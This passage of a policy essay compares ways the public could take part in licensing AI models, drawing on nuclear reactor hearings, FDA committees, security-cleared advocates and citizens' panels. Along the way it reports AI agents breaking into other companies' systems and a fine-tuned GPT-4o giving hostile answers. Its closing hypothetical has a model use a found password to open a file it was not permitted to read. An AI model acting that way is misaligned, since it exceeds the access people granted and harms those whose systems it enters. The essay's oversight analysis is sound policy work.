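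In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere find that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing each have technical and institutional problems that their supporters tend to overlook. A licensing agency would need reliable ways to measure a model's safety, and staff who could use them. A licence could also protect established companies from new competitors.

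If these critics are right, there is little need to decide whether model licensing should have intervenors. The public would do better to take part in decisions about using AI in a hospital, a school or a benefits office, where people know the setting and can describe what went wrong.

The events of 2026 count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Sanders' office says companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their AI got out of control and broke into other companies' systems. In the July case, the agents belonged to the developer, so a rule for hospitals or banks could not have prevented the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that these were failures of ordinary computer security, and that liability and better-isolated test systems would deal with them without a licence. Their argument and Guha's would look stronger if most serious harms over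 the next few years came from how customers used models, while licensing would look better if most came from abilities that a test before release would have revealed. The proposed incident databases would provide much of this evidence, which is a good reason to create them before settling the argument.

### Where the reactor comparison holds

Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's plan by comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which have long had to meet public terms before doing business. AI companies most resemble nuclear operators in how much more they know than the bystanders they could harm.

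An outsider with the right to object is also more useful when the regulator has a reason to want the product to succeed. Congress addressed this conflict between promoting and regulating an industry for nuclear power when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would give AI testing to the Energy Department, which also promotes the use of AI in science. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would give the main role to the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American business.

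### Where it breaks down

A reactor stays where it was built, so the people living near it know it could affect them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the data centre, where the public has the most power. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill, would stop construction until Congress passed protections that included community approval rights, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. A town could therefore reject the building and its demand for electricity, but the company could train the same model elsewhere, and the town's residents would face the same risks from it.

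A released model is more like a certified reactor design than a particular reactor, because one decision covers every copy. The NRC certifies designs by issuing a rule. Anyone may comment on the proposed rule, wherever they live, and the agency must respond to significant comments. This process suits a product that people use everywhere, but commenters cannot demand documents or question witnesses. The reactor system gives stronger rights to people near a particular plant partly because there are few enough of them to take part in a hearing.

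Reactors also have mature safety rules. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its first AI safety rules, and each verification organisation would propose its own benchmarks and methods. Two developers could be judged by different tests, and an objector would have trouble showing that either had failed.

The final difference is how long the approved product lasts and how much it changes. A reactor licence runs for 40 years, long enough to justify a careful hearing, and the owner amends it along the way. These amendments once caused a dispute like the one AI updates would cause. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC let the plant's owner vent radioactive krypton gas without first holding a hearing that Steven Sholly and others had requested. In *Sholly v. NRC* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Atomic Energy Act required the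 hearing first, even if the change posed no significant hazard. Congress then amended the Act, effective January 1983, so that the NRC could immediately approve changes that posed no significant hazard and hold any hearing afterwards.

An AI regulator could borrow that rule for minor updates, but it would have trouble identifying them. Engineers can usually trace what a new pump will affect, whereas a seemingly narrow change to an AI model can alter unrelated behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) used 6,000 examples to train OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the altered model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, including remarks that AI should enslave humans. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to its hazard. The FRONTIER Act requires the department to define which modifications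 are substantial, and this would probably be one of its hardest rules to write.

### What polls have found

Pollsters more often ask whether the government should regulate AI than who should decide whether a model is safe. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Most (58%) said not far enough, 21% said too far, and the rest were unsure. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

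In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults who should test and evaluate AI systems for safety. Some 72% chose independent experts, more than chose the government or the companies. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

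By November 2026 AI had become an election issue. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one afraid of superintelligence.

The surveys suggest that people want someone independent to check the companies and do not entirely trust the government to do it. A hearing before independent judges would fit that preference, but so would the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, who would involve the public much less. Respondents were not asked to choose between the two or told what a hearing costs. A more useful survey question would describe a new model that the regulator's staff consider safe, and ask whether the company should be able to release it now or have to wait three months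 while an opponent's experts question the evidence before independent judges.

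## Forms of participation that could be attached to an AI licence

A legislature that wants the public to take part in AI licensing could copy the reactor hearing, but governments also use other methods that cost less or reach more people. The table compares six of them. Its time limits come from existing practice, mostly in the United States.

| Design | Who takes part | Question | What they see | Time | What the decision-maker must do |
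|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested hearing | People with standing and an admissible contention | A specific fault in one application | Public documents, and confidential ones under a protective order | 147 to 262 days at the NRC | Rule on each admitted contention and give reasons |
| Rulemaking on the safety standard | Anyone | What every applicant must prove | The proposed rule and the agency's published reasons | Seven to eight months for two recent NRC rules | Answer significant comments |
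| Answered comments on each licence | Anyone, or only people with standing | Any point about one application | Public documents | At least 30 days for many environmental permits, plus time to reply | Answer significant comments before deciding |
| Expert advisory committee | Appointed experts, with a short session for the public | Questions chosen by the agency | Experts can see more than the public | A day or two, during the staff review | Consider the advice |
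| Security-cleared advocate | One person or office, at public expense | Whether the evidence, including secret evidence, supports the decision | Much of what the regulator sees | Depends on the case | Hear the advocate before ruling |
| Citizens' panel | People chosen largely by lot | Which risks are worth taking | Briefings from both sides | Weeks to months | Whatever the government promised beforehand |

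### A shorter contested hearing

The contested hearing is the only design here that lets members of the public demand documents and get a ruling on their own evidence. It is also the slowest way to handle a single application, but a regulator could shorten it.

In its March 2026 proposal, the NRC (2026) asked whether to make more use of Subpart K, a procedure it already has for some disputes about storing spent fuel. Each side gives the board a detailed written summary of its facts and arguments on the admitted contentions, and the board then hears oral argument. The board holds an evidentiary hearing only if the parties genuinely dispute specific facts, the Commission's decision is likely to depend on those facts, and a hearing is likely to settle them.

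Orange County, North Carolina, went through this procedure when it opposed a plan to store more spent fuel at the Shearon Harris plant. In 2001 the board ruled for the company without an evidentiary hearing. An AI regulator could use the same procedure for arguments about whether a developer ran enough tests, because judges can often settle these from written submissions. It would work badly for a claim that an employee hid a result, because the board would need to question witnesses to know whether the dispute was genuine.

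### Rulemaking on the safety standard

Under this option, the public helps set the standard, and agency staff alone decide whether each model meets it. The agency would write the standard the way the NRC certifies a reactor design, by publishing a proposal and answering significant comments from anyone, with or without standing. People harmed by the final rule could challenge it in court.

The NRC's rule on reusing test data from government demonstration reactors shows what comments can achieve. The agency proposed it on 2 April 2026, received 136 separate submissions and adopted it on 22 October. Supporters included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and two reactor companies. According to FedScoop, the agency responded to critics who feared lower safety standards by adding a subsection confirming that the standards still applied. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE,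 DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the final text also gives examples of the information an applicant can use. Both additions clarified the rule, but the agency still adopted the policy the critics opposed.

Comments on the contested-hearing rule had more effect. The NRC dropped its plans to require lawyers and to make the parties argue the merits early. Both plans had critics besides the intervenors. Pillsbury, which represents applicants, sided with their usual opponents, the intervenors, against early merits arguments. It called the arguments "ill-advised" because companies would have to prepare evidence against contentions that boards usually reject.

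Sometimes comments delay a decision without changing it. The NRC tried to put an end date on its requirement that designers of new reactors assess the effects of an airliner crash. Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC withdrew the change after significant public objections, answered them, and reissued it with the same outcome. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) found that, across many lower-profile federal rules, agencies tended to move final rules towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what other groups wanted.

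An agency can also avoid taking public comment. In November 2025 the NRC rescinded several of its procedural rules with an immediately effective final rule. Three Mile Island Alert complains that the NRC took no public comment before it changed the mandatory hearing in 2026.

For AI, a public rulemaking would supply the standards that a contention needs, and one argument about a testing method would cover every developer. But nobody outside the agency would check whether a particular developer had met the standards. At Byron, the intervenors argued that the company had not shown that it followed the rules on inspectors' qualifications. They did not object to the rules themselves.

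### Written comments on each licence

In March 2026 the NRC also asked whether it should abolish contentions. Petitioners would still have had to show standing, but they could then have commented on the proposed licence and received what the NRC called "a decision on their comments" without meeting the requirements for contentions.

This would have helped people whose objections fail for lack of detail. Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, for instance, would have received an answer about the dam upstream of Oconee. But an intervenor with a strong case would have lost a great deal, because the question did not mention testimony or an exchange of documents, or specify who would decide. If the NRC's staff decided, they would be judging objections to their own review. C-10 needed an evidentiary hearing to get its four conditions at Seabrook, because the staff had already reviewed and approved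 NextEra's method.

Pillsbury wanted to tighten the existing system by having boards keep ruling on standing and contentions together, because a successful appeal on standing alone could send a case back to the beginning, perhaps after the first hearing had ended. It also wanted the NRC's Secretary to dismiss petitions that entirely ignored one of the requirements.

The final rule kept contentions. The National Law Review reports that it also made their requirements more exact, which moved the process slightly further from an open comment system.

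For many pollution permits, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already publishes a draft, takes comments for at least 30 days, and must answer the significant ones when it issues the final permit. For several types of permit, people who commented can then appeal to the Environmental Appeals Board, a panel of judges inside the agency.

That board can make the agency do better work. In December 2010, after Alaska Native and environmental groups appealed, it sent back air permits for Shell's exploratory drilling off Alaska because it found that the EPA had not properly analysed how nitrogen dioxide would affect Native communities. The agency redid the analysis and issued new permits in 2011, which the board upheld in January 2012. Without the right to appeal to the board, the groups could have challenged the EPA's original decision only in court.

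Open comment periods also attract fake comments. When the Federal Communications Commission reconsidered its rules on internet providers in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign that broadband companies had funded. An agency need not count comments as votes, but its staff must still find the useful ones. The NRC's version would have reduced this problem by requiring standing, but it would also have excluded outside experts.

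### Expert committees that meet in public

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on some of the drugs and medical devices it reviews. A typical drug committee includes doctors, statisticians, a consumer representative and a non-voting industry representative. The FDA checks members for financial conflicts but can grant waivers. It publishes briefing documents, usually at least two days before the meeting, with trade secrets removed. At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their evidence, and members of the public speak for about an hour. The committee discusses the agency's questions and often votes.

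The FDA does not have to follow its advisory committees' votes. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, found that the agency approved 97% of the drugs and new uses that committees supported at meetings from 2010 to 2021, and about a third of those they opposed. This agreement does not prove that committees influence the FDA, because both usually look at the same evidence.

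The best-known disagreement concerned Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, ten of eleven committee members voted that one favourable trial was not enough to show that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, and three committee members resigned. The committee's published discussion still gave doctors and insurers the case against the drug. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage, and the manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024.

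The public's part in these meetings is small and can be one-sided. Abola and Prasad (2016) studied speakers at the FDA's cancer drug committee and found that about 30% reported financial ties, such as travel costs paid by the company. Most speakers supported approval. Companies can pay for grateful patients to attend, but patients whom the drug failed rarely come.

An AI committee could fit inside the staff review, so it need not delay a release. Finding members would be harder, because many of the best-qualified people work for developers or own their shares. The agency would also control the committee's agenda. The number of FDA drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and in 2025 the head of the agency's drug centre said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs. The NRC narrowed the role of its similar committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards,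 in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). Legislators who wanted an AI committee to examine every major model would have to require it in the statute.

### A public advocate with clearance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorises secret surveillance in the United States, normally hears only from the government. Since 2015 it has had a list of outside lawyers and experts who are eligible for security clearances. The court must appoint one to argue in a case that raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate.

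These advocates have changed decisions. In 2018 they argued against the FBI's procedures for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans. The court found that the procedures broke the law, a higher court largely agreed in 2019, and the government revised them. The court had no such advocate when it approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications. An advocate might not have found them, because many of the missing facts were in the FBI's own files. An AI advocate would therefore need access to a developer's records as well as its application.

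Since the late 1990s, Britain has used security-vetted lawyers, called special advocates, in some immigration and terrorism cases to represent people who may not see the secret evidence. After reading that evidence, an advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with the person she represents, so she cannot freely ask him whether he has an alibi. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that this was unfair where the open evidence was too vague for the person to answer. An advocate in AI licensing would have a milder version of this problem, because she could not describe a secret test to an outside chemist and ask whether it made sense.

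American states also fund advocates for electricity customers, though without the security clearance. When NextEra and Dominion Energy sought Virginia's approval for a merger in 2026, the regulator's staff and the attorney general's Division of Consumer Counsel proposed 117 conditions. T&D World's *NextEra-Dominion Merger Hearings Could Influence Nationwide Re-Examination of Legacy Utility Rate Frameworks* reports that the companies accepted 101 as proposed, asked for changes to 14 and disputed two. They also rejected the Consumer Counsel's proposed three-year cap on rates. The article does not separate the advocate's conditions from the staff's, so it is unclear how many of the accepted conditions came from the advocate.

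A public advocate in AI licensing could get a clearance before any application arrived, which would avoid the 180 days that an NRC background check can take. She could also learn from one case to the next, which volunteer groups rarely can. But a single office can be captured, or underfunded by a government that dislikes its work. She would also have to decide for herself what the public wanted, and some of the public would disagree.

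### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen at random and balanced to match the population. They hear from experts on several sides, discuss the question and make a recommendation.

South Korea used a citizens' panel in a reactor dispute. President Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned against nuclear power, suspended work on the partly built Shin Kori 5 and 6 reactors in 2017 and promised to respect the panel's conclusion. Its 471 members studied the arguments for about a month and then met for three days in October. At the start, 37% of them wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and 36% were undecided. At the end, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to stop. Moon let construction resume, although the result went against his position. A majority also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, which was in line with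 his wider policy.

A panel works less well if nobody has agreed how its answer will affect the decision. In 2016 about two-thirds of a 350-member citizens' jury in South Australia rejected a proposal to store other countries' nuclear waste. Premier Jay Weatherill responded by suggesting a referendum. He dropped the storage proposal in 2017 after the opposition party turned against it.

The Korean panel decided whether the country should finish two reactors, not whether their cooling systems were adequate. An AI panel would likewise be more useful on a question like how much risk of misuse to accept for faster medical research. It could answer that before the regulator wrote its standard, and officials could then apply the answer to many licences. Convening a panel for each model would take too long, and its members would have to rely on experts for nearly every fact.

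Another method is to put a member of the public on the body that decides. Ohio's Power Siting Board, which approves the sites of large power plants, has seven voting members. Six are state officials, and the governor appoints the seventh, a public member who must be an engineer, according to Dickinson Wright's *Nuclear Siting Process In Ohio* (2026). The NRC, not the board, decides whether a reactor is safe. A public member can follow the case from within the board, but the officials can outvote her.

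### The public's part in current AI rules

The AI laws that American states and the European Union had passed by December 2026 let outsiders read documents, report problems and, in some cases, complain, but they do not create a licensing case that outsiders could join.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and will also leave enforcement to the attorney general. A New Yorker who thinks a published safety plan is inadequate will be able to write to officials, but they will not have to rule on her objection.

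Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can see things that a developer would never show an intervenor and come back each year. But professionals carry out audits, so an audit involves public participation only if outsiders can read the findings or suggest what to examine.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who checks AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have reduced the public's role in one respect, by making it harder for an injured person to win in court. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and set up a way for people to report misconduct by auditors, but not problems with the models themselves.

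The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders a somewhat larger role. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. Companies that build products on such a model can complain to the Commission that the model's developer has broken the rules, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. Individuals can complain to national authorities about AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications. The Commission must consider some complaints, but complainants do not become parties to a case against a developer. The public had its largest influence earlier, when about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups helped draft the voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance.

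The September 2026 White House accord between President Trump and six technology companies contains no equivalent. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so even the government cannot enforce it in court.

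### Legislative hearings

Legislators can question AI companies in public without a licensing law. Sam Altman testified to the US Senate in 2023, and an Australian inquiry examined OpenAI's breaches in October 2026. No licence depended on either hearing.

These hearings can cover subjects that a licensing board would exclude, such as whether the law itself is too weak. Committees that can compel evidence can also find what a regulator missed. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a US House committee spent about 18 months investigating how the aircraft had won approval. It reported that Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds, but one of the company's own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. Boeing had not told the regulator about the test. Congress tightened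 the approval process in December 2020.

By then the aircraft had crashed twice. Legislative inquiries usually follow a disaster or scandal like this, and the politicians who run them choose the witnesses and can lose interest. Members of the public can send in evidence, but nobody has to answer it. A committee cannot refuse a licence, though it can embarrass a company or change the law.

### One application under three designs

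Suppose a developer applies on 1 March 2028 to release a model that can work on a customer's computer for hours without supervision. A regulation requires it to show that the model does not exceed the permissions a customer gives it. The regulator's staff plan to finish their review on 29 June. The application has three faults, and the staff have noticed none of them:

- **Short tests.** The public summary describes 500 tests, none longer than ten minutes, although customers will leave the model running overnight.
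- **A missing result.** In one longer trial, the model found a password and opened a file that it had no permission to read. The engineers blamed a mistake in the test set-up and left the trial out of the summary. Only a confidential log records it.
- **Wrong doses.** Hospital pharmacists have noticed that the company's current model sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams. The new model does the same, and no regulation covers it.

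**In a contested hearing** on the NRC's focused timetable, petitions are due on 15 April. A research group files a contention about the short tests. The developer answers, the group replies by 17 May, and the board admits the contention on 16 June. The parties then exchange documents, testify and get a decision by 4 October. This last stage takes 110 days, near the bottom of Gayed's range of 3.5 to 4.5 months for the NRC's new evidentiary stage.

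The board would probably order longer tests. The group might also find the missing result, because the log bears on its contention, but the developer could argue that the log was an internal communication it did not have to disclose. The pharmacists would fail because they could not name a legal requirement that the model broke. The developer would have to wait 97 days after the end of the staff review to release the model. If the losing side appealed under the timetable that the NRC proposed in March 2026, both sides would finish their filings in 47 days and the Commission would aim to rule 60 days later, on 19 January 2029.

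Under **answered comments**, anyone can write to the regulator until 31 March, and the staff reply when they announce their decision on 29 June. A pharmacist describes the wrong doses in two paragraphs. The staff would have no rule to enforce, but they could raise the fault with the developer, which would have a strong reason to fix it before hospitals heard about it. The research group also comments on the short tests. The staff might ask for longer ones, or might reply that they judge ten minutes to be enough, and the group could not cross-examine them. Nobody outside would learn of the missing result. The release would be delayed only if the staff asked for more tests.

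**A cleared advocate** receives the full application and access to the developer's test logs from the regulator on 1 March. She reports on 30 April. A board hears her and the developer in a closed session on 31 May and rules by 29 June. She would notice the short tests and has the best chance of finding the missing result, though she might overlook one log among thousands in 60 days. She would not find the wrong doses, because the file contains nothing about them. The public would read in a summary that the board had required further tests, but might not learn that the model had used a stolen password.

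| Fault | Contested hearing | Answered comments | Cleared advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tests | Caught, with a binding ruling | Raised, but the staff can disagree | Caught |
| Missing result | Possibly caught | Missed | Probably caught |
| Wrong doses | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Decision | 4 October | 29 June | 29 June |

These results depend on what the developer publishes, what the standard requires and how long the staff's review takes. If the developer's summary had left out the length of the tests, the research group would have had nothing specific to challenge in its contention or its comment, and only the advocate could have found the fault. If a public rulemaking in 2027 had required tests as long as the model's intended use, the staff could have sent the application back in March. If the staff's review had lasted until October, the hearing would not have delayed the developer.
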